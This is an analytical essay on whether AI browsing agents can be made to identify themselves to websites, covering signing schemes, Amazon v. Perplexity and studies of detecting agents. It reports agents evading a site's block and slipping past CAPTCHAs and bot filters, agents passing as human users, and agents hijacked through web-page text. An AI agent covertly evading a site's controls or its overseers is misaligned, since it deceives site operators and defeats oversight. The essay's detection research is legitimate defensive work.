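Cloudflare and Akamai handle traffic for about half of the most popular sites, so few agent operators could ignore a rule from them that agents must sign their requests. But people's browsers don't sign, so neither company can refuse every unsigned request. They could enforce the rule only against agents they recognise in some other way, which is fairly easy when the agent runs in a data centre and hard when it runs in somebody's own browser. The rule also gives operators little reason to sign while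 many sites refuse agents that identify themselves, because signed agents may be refused too.

A website can also require agents to sign in its terms of service, and courts can enforce those terms. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the case of hiQ, a company that scraped LinkedIn profiles. An appeals court held that scraping public pages was not hacking. But a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. Unlike LinkedIn, however, a site visited by a covert agent usually won't know whom to sue.

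AI companies could make signing a condition of paid access to their models and cut off customers who didn't comply. But nobody could withdraw access from an operator who runs a downloaded model on their own machine.

Visa and Mastercard already require signatures from the agents they approve. They could push other agents to sign by changing who pays for fraud, as they did in the United States in October 2015, when they made merchants without chip-card readers liable for much of the fraud with counterfeit cards. A bank might, for instance, refuse to cover mistakes by unregistered agents. But it would first have to know that an agent had made the purchase, and the cardholder would have a good reason not to mention it.

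### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with "natural persons", meaning human beings, must design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty would probably apply if Maya's agent discussed her shoes with a shop's support staff in a chat window. It would not apply when the agent loads the shop's pages and fills in the checkout form, because the agent is then interacting only with a server.

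California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, comes slightly closer. Its definition of a "person" includes companies, so a shop might count as the party that a bot misleads. But the law covers a bot only if its user hides that it is a bot in order to deceive someone about the content of a communication, and only if the aim is to encourage a sale or influence a vote. An agent that honestly orders shoes and pays for them deceives nobody in that sense. Newer disclosure laws in Utah and Maine protect consumers who talk to a business's chatbot.

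One federal law, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, protects websites from software. It forbids anyone to bypass the security measures that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. It applies only to tickets, and software can comply without identifying itself.

None of these laws requires an agent to identify itself to a website. Ropes & Gray wrote in August 2026 that Congress and the states were increasingly interested in legislation that would address AI agents directly.

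### Amazon v. Perplexity

Without a specific law to rely on, Amazon tried to use hacking law to establish a similar duty. It targeted Comet, Perplexity's browser, whose built-in agent, the Assistant, works on the user's own computer and can shop in the user's Amazon account. Comet sends Chrome's User-Agent.

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that it didn't want Perplexity's AI products in its store. According to Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's assistant. Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's complaint alleges that Perplexity released an update that evaded it within 24 hours. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* of 31 October 2025, Amazon told Perplexity to stop "disguising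 Comet as a Google Chrome browser" and to identify its agents. Amazon sued in November.

Perplexity's use of Chrome's User-Agent header is excusable. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that the browsers Vivaldi and Brave also send it much of the time, because many sites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. But Perplexity could have identified the Assistant separately. OpenAI's agent, for example, sends the same header and adds a signature.

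On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The court reasoned that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

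On 4 August the appeals court threw the order out. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the technical facts behind the ruling. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back. Only the browser contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy, 2026). Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the federal law could make people who use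 such tools criminals.

The court limited its ruling to the word "access" and the facts of this case. It did not decide whether an agent must identify itself, and it left Amazon free to regulate its customers through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray point out that an agent whose own servers contact a site might fare worse. Cloud agents work that way, so hacking law may still be used against them while doing little about local agents, which are harder to recognise.

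The line between a user acting alone and a company acting for them is also easy to move. Amazon's lawyer argued in court that the user cannot be acting alone, because the Assistant stops working as soon as it loses its connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's machine that would work without a connection, and doubts that Amazon would be any happier with that.

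Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law, and that it accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted.

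Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon had also asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta had declined. An Amazon spokesperson said such applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate".

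That statement demands openness from agents but also claims a right to refuse them. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that Amazon already blocks ChatGPT-User, which identifies itself by name. Observers noticed the first signed requests from Muse about three weeks after the block. Meta may have hoped that signing would get Muse back into the store, but Amazon's position didn't promise that. Lawmakers could require agents to identify themselves and also limit when a site may turn away those that do. Operators of local agents would then have much less to lose by signing.

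### Email: nearly universal, and full of signed spam

Email has had a scheme much like Web Bot Auth since 2007. Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the server that sends a message signs it, and the sender's domain publishes the public key for receiving servers to fetch. A later standard, DMARC, lets a domain's owner publish instructions for handling mail that uses the domain's name but fails the checks.

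For years large mail providers accepted mail without either. Google and Yahoo changed this in February 2024. Anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts now needs DKIM, a published list of permitted sending addresses and a DMARC record. Microsoft introduced similar rules for Outlook.com in May 2025. Senders had to comply, even though no law required it, because a few companies received so much of the world's mail.

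The rules worked quickly. Google says Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and 265 billion fewer in 2024 than the year before. Smaller senders have moved more slowly. EasyDMARC, which sells tools for managing these records, examined 1.8 million leading domains and found DMARC records on about 27% in 2023 and 48% in 2025. Many of those records are set up only to have receivers report failures, not reject the mail.

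Spammers can sign as well. They register a domain, publish a key and pass every check, because the checks establish only that the mail came from that domain. In 2023, before the new rules, Cloudflare reported that 89% of the unwanted messages it detected had passed at least one of the standard checks. DKIM and DMARC have made it harder to send mail in a bank's name, but they have done much less to separate good senders from bad, and mail providers still rely on content filters and domain reputation for that.

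### Caller ID: a legal duty with a large gap

American phone companies sign calls because a 2019 act of Congress led regulators to require it, by June 2021 for large companies and within the next two years for most small ones. Under the system, called STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company attaches a signature that covers the calling number and a grade. An A means the company knows the customer and knows they may use the number. A B means it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network.

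Even so, only about 40% of calls still had a signature on arrival in late 2024, according to TransNexus, which sells software to phone companies. Many calls cross older equipment that cannot carry the signature, and the original rules exempted those parts of the network. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence about the caller.

Signing has not reduced automated calls much either. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimates that Americans received 58.5 billion in 2019 and 52.8 billion in 2024, though these totals include wanted calls such as appointment reminders.

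Some abusive calls carry the highest grade of signature, an A. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The calls displayed the number of a former state party official who had nothing to do with them. Lingo Telecom had signed them with an A because its customer said it could use the numbers. Lingo later paid $1 million to settle with the regulator. The penalty suggests that signatures are useful because they give investigators a company to hold responsible, provided that a regulator can punish companies that sign carelessly. Web Bot Auth has no such regulator, and anyone can sign.

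Email and phone systems don't need a detector, because a mail server or phone company signs for all its customers, human or automated, and a receiver can see at once that a signature is missing. On the web, only agents sign. A spammer has to follow Gmail's signing rules or lose access to Gmail's users, but a covert web agent can also avoid signing by passing for a person. To prevent this, ordinary browsers would have to sign for people too, so every person's visit would carry some kind of credential.

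### Who would become the gatekeeper?

If sites admit only agents that sign, someone has to decide which signatures count, and today that is often Cloudflare. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, agrees that signing requests is the right approach but objects that Cloudflare runs the checks, the list of approved agents and the rules that sites apply to them. He calls this quality control for Cloudflare's customers and gatekeeping for the wider web. New and niche agents start at a disadvantage.

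A deeper objection is that websites should not choose their visitors' software. Educated Guesswork compares agents with ad blockers. If a site's terms can require an agent to identify itself, they could also require a browser to disclose that it blocks ads, and the site could then shut it out. Amazon sells places in its search results, which an agent can skip. A brief in the case, EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the browser maker Mozilla and others joined, warns against giving companies "veto power" over how the public uses information on their sites. The appeals court was somewhat sympathetic, and MediaPost quotes its view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

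This objection is strongest against a duty to identify combined with an unlimited right to refuse. It is weaker against identification alone, because a shop has an ordinary interest in knowing whether a person or a program is using a customer's account, particularly when text on a web page can take control of the program.

Using contract law against agents puts users at risk, because they are the ones who agreed to the terms. In comments added to McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. If it could, people who didn't check the terms of every site they visited could face serious legal risks without knowing it.

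### Small and open-source operators

Signing costs a company little, but an open-source project cannot safely put a shared private key in its public code, because anybody could copy the key and sign as the project. Each person who installs the agent would therefore need their own key and a domain to publish it on. Most people have neither, and the Web Bot Auth draft advises against personal keys because sites could use them to track people.

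The project could run a service that signs for its users, but volunteers may reasonably decline to do so. They would have to pay for the service and take responsibility for what strangers did with the project's signature, and they might be able to see which sites those strangers visited. Requiring signatures only from high-volume agents could partly solve this. Mail providers have a similar threshold, applying their strictest requirements only to senders of more than 5,000 messages a day. This would spare hobbyists, but it would also leave a large group of honest agents unsigned.

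### What identification is for

Identifying agents was a recurring theme when IETF engineers met in San Francisco in November 2026, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent* (Flanagan, 2026), a consultant's account of the meeting. In a joint session, two working groups discussed whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The difference matters when an agent creates a second agent to do part of a job, because it isn't obvious what a website needs to know about the second one.

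Flanagan asks why anyone should identify an agent and gives several possible reasons. If an agent overspends, a record of who was involved and what authority they had helps settle who pays. Identifying agents can also let a site offer them a more efficient way to exchange information and separate legitimate requests from attacks. A business may also want to know that a visitor will never look at its advertisements. These purposes require different information, and some do not require the agent's identity. For example, a site deciding whether an agent may take an action may need proof of authority but not the name of the person who gave it.

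Flanagan worries mainly about users' privacy. An agent's instructions can reveal far more than a list of visited pages. Someone might ask for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain sum and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline's site doesn't need all of that, but if agents carry identifiers that several services can match, someone could piece it together. Flanagan also mentions people who use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate. Requiring them to declare the agent might amount to making them disclose the disability.

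### The defenders' replies

Supporters of signing answer that the open web is already closing. In the OpenID Foundation's white paper, South argues that protecting the open web "from lockdown" will require strong authentication of web agents. A site that cannot tell a welcome agent from a scraper may block both or put its pages behind a login, which hurts people too. South shares the concern about gatekeepers and warns that a separate identity system for each vendor would burden developers and create new security weaknesses.

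Open key directories and competing registries help by letting a site recognise agents without relying on Cloudflare's list. Nemethi similarly wants a directory that does not depend on one verifier. However, South criticises a related system that lets any program register itself and get credentials, because it fills up with anonymous clients. If a list's operator checks its members, the list is more informative, but the operator becomes a gatekeeper again.

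Anonymous credentials address the privacy problem by letting an agent prove it is in good standing without giving a name. Suppose an issuer, perhaps the company where Maya has her agent account, vouches for her. Her agent's software picks a random number, disguises it and sends the disguised version to the issuer, which signs it without seeing the original. The software then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The agent shows the number and signature to a shop, which checks them with the issuer's public key and rejects any number it has seen before. The shop learns only that the issuer vouched for somebody. Even if the shop and the issuer compared records, they could not match the number to Maya, as long as the issuer had signed for many other people too.

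In a simplified version with RSA, a common signature method, the issuer signs a number *m* by raising it to a secret power *d*, and anyone can reverse this by raising the result to a public power *e*. All results are remainders after division by a large public number. To disguise *m*, the agent's software picks a second random number, *r*, and sends the issuer *m* × *r*^*e*. The issuer raises this to the power *d*, which gives *m*^*d* × *r* because *d* and *e* cancel out, and sends back the result. The software divides this by *r* to get *m*^*d*, the issuer's signature on *m*.

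The IETF published standards for such tokens, called Privacy Pass, in 2024. Apple's devices have used them since 2022 to spare people CAPTCHAs, and Cloudflare has proposed versions for agents that limit how many requests each credential allows. They suit a site that wants to keep out large volumes of automated traffic. They are much less useful for identifying who is responsible for abuse, because a shop that receives a fraudulent order cannot learn from the issuer which customer sent it. A covert operator with an ordinary paid account could collect tokens too, and its agent would be harder to trace than one whose signature named a domain.

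## Can a site recognise an agent that does not sign?

Covert operators do not have to sign, so a site has to recognise their agents by other means. In four studies from 2026, researchers told AI agents from people almost perfectly by the traces each left behind. This is good evidence that a site can recognise many of today's agents, although the studies mostly tested agents as their makers supply them. The studies also involved few people, so they are weak evidence that a detector would rarely mistake a person for an agent.

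### Three kinds of evidence

Network traces arrive with the first request. The site sees the visitor's IP address and can look up whether it belongs to a data centre or a home internet provider. It also sees the list of encryption methods that the visitor's software sends when it starts an encrypted connection. The contents and order of this list differ between programs. JA4, a popular tool, condenses the list into a short code, which the site can compare with the codes of known browsers and bots.

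Once the page has loaded, the site can also check browser characteristics. A script, which is a small program that runs in the visitor's browser, reads details such as the screen size, time zone, fonts and number of processor cores. An unusual value can reveal an agent. In two of the studies, for example, ChatGPT's agent reported a processor with 13 cores.

Behaviour takes the longest to collect. The script records when the visitor presses and releases each key, how the page scrolls and where the mouse pointer goes.

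A site gets no browser or behavioural evidence from a visitor that never runs the script. This can happen when software sends requests to the interfaces a company provides for phone apps and other programs (Pogorelec, 2026, *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test*).

### How well the traces separate agents from people

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop for keyboards and reply in a forum. They ran seven agents on it, 1,000 times each. Five were commercial products: ChatGPT's agent, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Manus. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open-source. For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks in 546 sessions on their own computers.

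The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to attribute each session to one of the seven agents or to a person. They used 80% of the sessions for training and the remaining 20% for testing.

They measured its success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For Comet, precision is the share of sessions labelled "Comet" that really were Comet's. Recall is the share of Comet's sessions that the classifier labelled correctly. The formula is:

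F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score of 1 means no errors. If precision were 90% and recall 60%, F1 would be 0.72, slightly below their ordinary average of 0.75, because the formula gives more weight to the lower of the two.

The classifier's F1, averaged over the seven agents and the people, was 0.82 with browser characteristics alone, 0.999 with behaviour alone, and 1.000 with both. With browser characteristics alone, it mainly confused Atlas, Browser Use and Claude with one another, because they ran on the same computers and reported the same characteristics. The 0.82 therefore does not mean that it often took agents for people.

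The agents behaved very differently from the students. The students left an average of 120 milliseconds between keystrokes, with a lot of variation, while the agents that typed left less than 10. Other agents pasted their text or filled in a whole field at once. None of the seven agents moved the pointer across the page; it appeared where they clicked. The classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance with both kinds of evidence and about three minutes with behaviour alone, and many real visits are shorter than that.

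Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with different agents in *Whose Agent Are You?*. They ran six agents 30 times each, asked 30 people to do the same tasks, and separated all of them perfectly by behaviour. Network traces were less useful for identifying the agent, because those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were almost identical. Request timing was unreliable for recognising humans, with an F1 score of 0.54 for people.

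### Which defences let agents through

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested the defences that websites already use. The team, led by researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, built ten nearly identical "honeysites", which are websites designed to observe the bots that visit them. One site had no defence, and each of the others had a different defence or combination of defences. In January and February 2026 the team sent six agents to the sites: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT's agent, Browser Use, Skyvern and Crawl4AI. To succeed, an agent generally had to open the page and submit a form.

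The table counts an agent as getting through if it did so in at least one of its ordinary set-ups. It leaves out modes that some makers offer for avoiding detection.

| Defence | Agents that got through, out of six |
|---|---|
| A robots.txt file asking bots to stay away | 6 |
| A filter that blocks the names of known bots | 6 |
| Anubis, which makes the visitor's browser do a calculation | 6 |
| Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors in the background | 5 |
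| Cloudflare's Turnstile, which checks the browser in the background | 5 |
| Cloudflare's free settings for blocking bots | 5 |
| Prosopo, a CAPTCHA | 3 |
| robots.txt, name filter, Turnstile and Cloudflare's settings together | 4 |
| robots.txt, name filter, Prosopo and Anubis together | 3 |

OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, which both ran locally, got past all nine when using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model. Prosopo stopped the most agents, but some of those failures were refusals. Claude for Chrome declined to solve the CAPTCHA in 20 attempts.

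The same agents were much easier to recognise than to stop. Fayolle and colleagues trained classifiers to identify each visitor as a particular tool or a person. F1 was 0.54 using IP addresses, 0.42 using the encryption lists, 0.93 using browser characteristics and 0.99 using all three. Cloud agents were easier to recognise than local ones, which shared a connection, and often the same encryption list, with the researchers' own browsers. The IP address alone was unreliable even for cloud agents, because two of them usually connected from home internet addresses. The modes for avoiding detection often made an agent easier to recognise, because they made the details it reported inconsistent.

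Wang and colleagues also put their site behind Cloudflare's free bot protection and turned on its controls for AI bots. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is on its list of verified bots and had probably identified itself. The comparison with their own classifier is somewhat unfair to Cloudflare, because they had trained the classifier on the same agents it had to find, and Cloudflare's paid products may do better.

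One likely reason for such failures is that many detectors can only classify a visitor as a person or a bot. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four classifiers on people and simulated bots, then tested them on sessions in which Claude controlled a browser. Three of the four misclassified between 30% and 39% of these sessions as human. The errors disappeared when the researchers added "agent" as a third category and trained the classifiers on examples of agent sessions.

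Companies that sell detection publish more dramatic figures. DataDome's *State of Bot & Agent Security Report, 2026* found that 65.3% of popular websites stopped none of its ten test bots and 2.4% stopped all ten. Only 3.1% stopped every bot that used a real browser. According to *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026), the company sent automated requests to the homepages of 21,491 sites in June 2026. DataDome has an interest in showing that sites need protection. A site may also let bots load its homepage and save its checks for the login page or checkout, so the figures probably overstate how exposed those pages are.

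### What the classifiers may have learned

A classifier uses any difference between its examples, including differences that have nothing to do with agents. Wang and colleagues ran their local agents on three of their own computers, while the students used other computers. The classifier could therefore separate the two groups by recognising the researchers' computers from their browser characteristics. No student's browser matched an agent's, but Wang and colleagues warn that this may not hold in practice. Maya's laptop agent, for example, works in her usual browser, so the two would match.

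Kang and colleagues had a similar problem. To protect participants' privacy, they had people use the researchers' laptop, so the network traces labelled "human" all came from one machine. Their finding about behaviour is more reliable, since the people and the agents did the same tasks. In Choudhary and colleagues' study, even the tasks differed. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while Claude filled in forms, read pages and logged in.

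Fayolle and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty because their human visits and their local agents used the same two computers. Browser characteristics still distinguished people from Claude for Chrome, which ran in the same version of Chrome. This is encouraging, but there were so few human visits that the difference could be something incidental, such as window size.

The classifier is also less accurate when the task changes. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, F1 from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser characteristics brought it back to at least 0.93, but those came from the same computers in training and testing. The lower figures are probably a better guide to how well behaviour alone would work on an unfamiliar site, though some of the errors may have been mistaking one agent for another. The only possible labels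 were "human" and the seven agents used in training, so the test does not show how the classifier would label an agent it was not trained on.

Finally, the classifiers may be recognising automation rather than AI. Choudhary and colleagues traced their signal to the software that controls the browser, not to the model's reasoning. An ordinary script using the same software could leave similar traces, so a site looking for undeclared agents would also find scrapers and bots that try stolen passwords. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that bots trying stolen passwords made 414,210 visits to one marketplace while posing as AI agents.

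### How often would a detector mistake a person for an agent?

FP-Agent's perfect score implies that the classifier, given both browser characteristics and behaviour, recognised every human session in the test. But 20% of 546 is only about 109 sessions, and a detector that makes occasional mistakes could easily classify that many correctly.

Suppose that a detector's false-positive rate, the share of human visitors it wrongly marks as agents, is *p*. If the sessions are independent, the chance that it makes no mistake in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual convention, a value of *p* is still plausible if this chance is at least 5%. The highest plausible value therefore solves:

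(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For FP-Agent it gives 3/109, or 2.8%. The test is therefore consistent with a detector that mistakes anywhere from none to nearly 3 in every 100 people for agents. The higher rate would matter a great deal if covert agents are rare.

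Even this limit is too low, because the 109 sessions are not independent. They came from at most 56 students, and someone who types or scrolls in an unusual way probably does so every time. If each student's sessions all succeeded or failed together, the test would contain at most 56 independent observations, and the limit would rise to at least 3/56, or 5.4%.

The split between training and testing makes this worse. Each student contributed nearly ten sessions on average, and Wang and colleagues do not say that they kept all of a student's sessions on the same side of the split. If they split the sessions at random, nearly every student in the test data would also have appeared in the training data. The classifier may have done well partly because it was trained on the same people's behaviour, whereas a real site constantly receives new visitors. A better test would train the classifier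 on some people and test it on others.

The other studies set weaker limits. Kang and colleagues had 30 human sessions, so even a perfect result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 10%. Fayolle and colleagues made all 40 of their human visits themselves, and each test would have included about eight. The rule of three is inaccurate for so few visits, but the full formula puts the upper limit at 31%. Choudhary and colleagues had many more human sessions and never mistook a person for an agent, but the difference in tasks could explain that.

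A convincing test would have to be much larger. To show that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to test about 3,000 independent people without mistaking any of them for an agent.

They would also need more varied participants. Students at one university are unlikely to represent everyone who shops online. Someone who uses a password manager fills in a whole field at once, as some agents do. People who dictate text or navigate by keyboard because of a disability also produce unusual patterns, and people on phones produce no mouse movements. A detector with a low average error rate could still repeatedly flag the same small group of people.

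Security companies see enough visitors to measure how often their detectors mistake people for agents, but they have no reliable labels for the visitors to a live site. A company that blocks a person as an agent may never learn of the mistake. Some companies don't report this error rate at all. *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes a test by Resemble AI, in which its own detector caught at least 98.8% of disguised agents and six rival tools caught far fewer. Resemble AI gave neither the sample size nor the error rate for people. A detector that flagged every visitor would catch 100% of agents, so the 98.8% means little without that error rate.

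### Will the traces last?

The traces that agents leave are already changing. Wang and colleagues saw the browser characteristics of ChatGPT's agent change during their experiment, and Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools within four months. In FP-Agent, no agent moved the pointer across the page. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, which used newer models, the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini agents did move it, and they typed character by character. The researchers tested different products on different sites, so the difference may not be a trend, but it shows that a site cannot rely on one sign to detect all agents. Kang and colleagues expect their classifier to get worse as agents change, and they did not test it on later versions.

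Many of these changes may have nothing to do with hiding. Developers rewrite browser-control software to make agents faster or more reliable. An agent that works from screenshots may also use a page more like a person does, because it gets a similar view of the page.

Covert agents are harder to recognise. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents they tested do not actively evade detection in their standard form, and they expect an arms race as agents become more like people. A detector that recognises a popular shopping assistant may miss an agent whose operator has studied how detectors work. The experiments therefore support the argument's second premise much better for ordinary agents than for the ones it is meant to expose. An agent that shares its user's browser and accounts is also hard to recognise, because many of its traces are the user's own.

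Sites can also improve their detectors. Some traces are difficult to remove, and combining several kinds of evidence makes an agent's inconsistencies easier to spot. Signing could help because it labels visits as coming from an agent, so a company such as Cloudflare could collect new examples every day and retrain its detector as agents change. But these examples would come mainly from declared cloud agents, and a detector trained on them might not be much better at recognising local or covert ones.

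Better detection of agents by their behaviour also puts people's privacy at risk. A site has to record how every visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse, and such records can identify individuals. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 people in which a minute of browsing was enough to remove about four fifths of a person's anonymity.

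## How much does a missing signature tell a site?

According to Meunier and Major, a site learns nothing from a missing signature. They added a passage on unsigned requests, which make up most web traffic, to their Web Bot Auth draft before the IETF working group adopted it. They write that a missing signature does not show that the sender is automated, human or "evading anything". The site can treat the request however it likes, but the draft provides no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently.

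This conflicts with the idea that widespread signing would expose covert agents. Meunier and Major are nearly right about a missing signature on its own. It becomes useful once most honest agents sign and a detector has marked the visitor as an agent. Even then, most of the visitors an ordinary website flagged this way would probably be people.

### People don't sign either

Evidence helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the evidence under the first explanation by its probability under the second.

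Suppose a site wants to know whether a visitor is a covert agent or a person, and assume for now that covert agents never sign. People don't sign either, because ordinary browsers don't. A missing signature is therefore equally likely from both, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If the site has 900 human visitors for every covert agent, it also has 900 unsigned human visitors for every unsigned covert agent.

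Wider use of Web Bot Auth would not change this. David Schinazi, a chair of the working group, said at its November 2025 meeting that end users are explicitly out of scope, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025).

If a share *q* of honest agents sign, an honest agent arrives unsigned with probability 1 − *q*. A covert agent always arrives unsigned, so it is 1/(1 − *q*) times as likely to do so as an honest one. This ratio is 1 when no honest agents sign and 10 when 90% do, and it grows without limit as *q* approaches 1. A missing signature can therefore help a site distinguish covert agents from honest ones, but not from people.

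Suppose a site has a million visitors, of whom 900,000 are people, 99,000 are honest agents and 1,000 are covert agents. The chance that a given visitor is a covert agent is 0.1%. If every honest agent signs, the other 901,000 visitors arrive unsigned. The chance that an unsigned visitor is a covert agent is then 0.11%, while the chance that the visitor is a person rises from 90% to 99.9%. From a missing signature, the site therefore learns very little about whether the visitor is a covert agent, and mainly learns that the visitor is probably human.

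### Adding a detector

In the argument under test, a site checks for signatures only after a detector has picked out the visitors that seem to be agents. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a site restricts visitors that behave like bots, for example by making rapid requests or trying to fetch every page, unless they authenticate.

Suppose that the site flags every unsigned visitor that its detector marks as an agent. The flagged visitors come from three groups:

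- There are *c* covert agents, and the detector recognises a share *s* of them, its hit rate. That gives *s* × *c* flags.
- There are *h* honest agents, of which (1 − *q*) × *h* don't sign. If the detector recognises these equally well, it flags *s* × (1 − *q*) × *h*.
- There are *u* people, and the detector has a false-positive rate of *f*, so it flags *f* × *u* of them.

Precision, the share of flagged visitors that really are covert agents, is the first number divided by the sum of all three:

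precision = *s* × *c* / (*s* × *c* + *s* × (1 − *q*) × *h* + *f* × *u*)

Give the invented site a detector that recognises 90% of agents and wrongly marks 1% of people:

| Honest agents that sign | Covert agents flagged | Honest agents flagged | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 89,100 | 9,000 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 900 | 8,910 | 9,000 | 4.8% |
| All | 900 | 0 | 9,000 | 9.1% |

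When every honest agent signs, the flag is ten times as precise. The site still catches 900 covert agents, but it has to check 9,900 flagged visitors instead of 99,000, which could determine whether checking is practical at all. Ten of every eleven flagged visitors are still people, and more signing can't reduce that share because none of the flagged visitors are honest agents.

Once all honest agents sign, any further improvement has to come from the detector. For at least half of the flagged visitors to be covert agents, the detector must wrongly flag no more than 900 people, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Published tests are too small to show that any detector is that accurate. For example, Wang and colleagues reported a perfect score, but their test was so small that the true false-positive rate could be nearly 3%.

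The next table gives the precision for several false-positive rates, with everything else unchanged:

| False-positive rate | No honest agents sign | 90% sign | All sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.4% | 50% |
| 0% | 1.0% | 9.2% | 100% |

A missing signature does little to identify covert agents unless nearly all honest agents sign and the detector rarely mistakes people for agents. If the detector wrongly flags 3% of people, the site flags 30 people for every covert agent even when all honest agents sign, and universal signing improves precision only about fourfold. If a tenth of honest agents remain unsigned, even a perfect detector leaves the site with 9,900 unsigned honest agents, about ten for every covert one.

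A detector with a 90% hit rate and a 1% error rate can still be wrong about most of the visitors it flags if few visitors are agents. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same problem in real systems that look for AI agents under an attacker's control. One of them gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless case 88% of the time. But when 2% of cases were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, the share of covert agents on the invented site, its estimated precision was 0.4%.

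### How a real site might differ

The invented site has far more agents than most real sites probably do. Known Agents' figures suggest that agents may make up less than 0.2% of visits. If they make up 0.2% of a million visitors and 1% of them are covert, the site has 20 covert agents, 1,980 honest ones and 998,000 people. With the 1% detector, universal signing raises precision only from 0.15% to 0.18%, because nearly all the flagged visitors are people either way. Signing becomes more useful as agents take a larger share of traffic.

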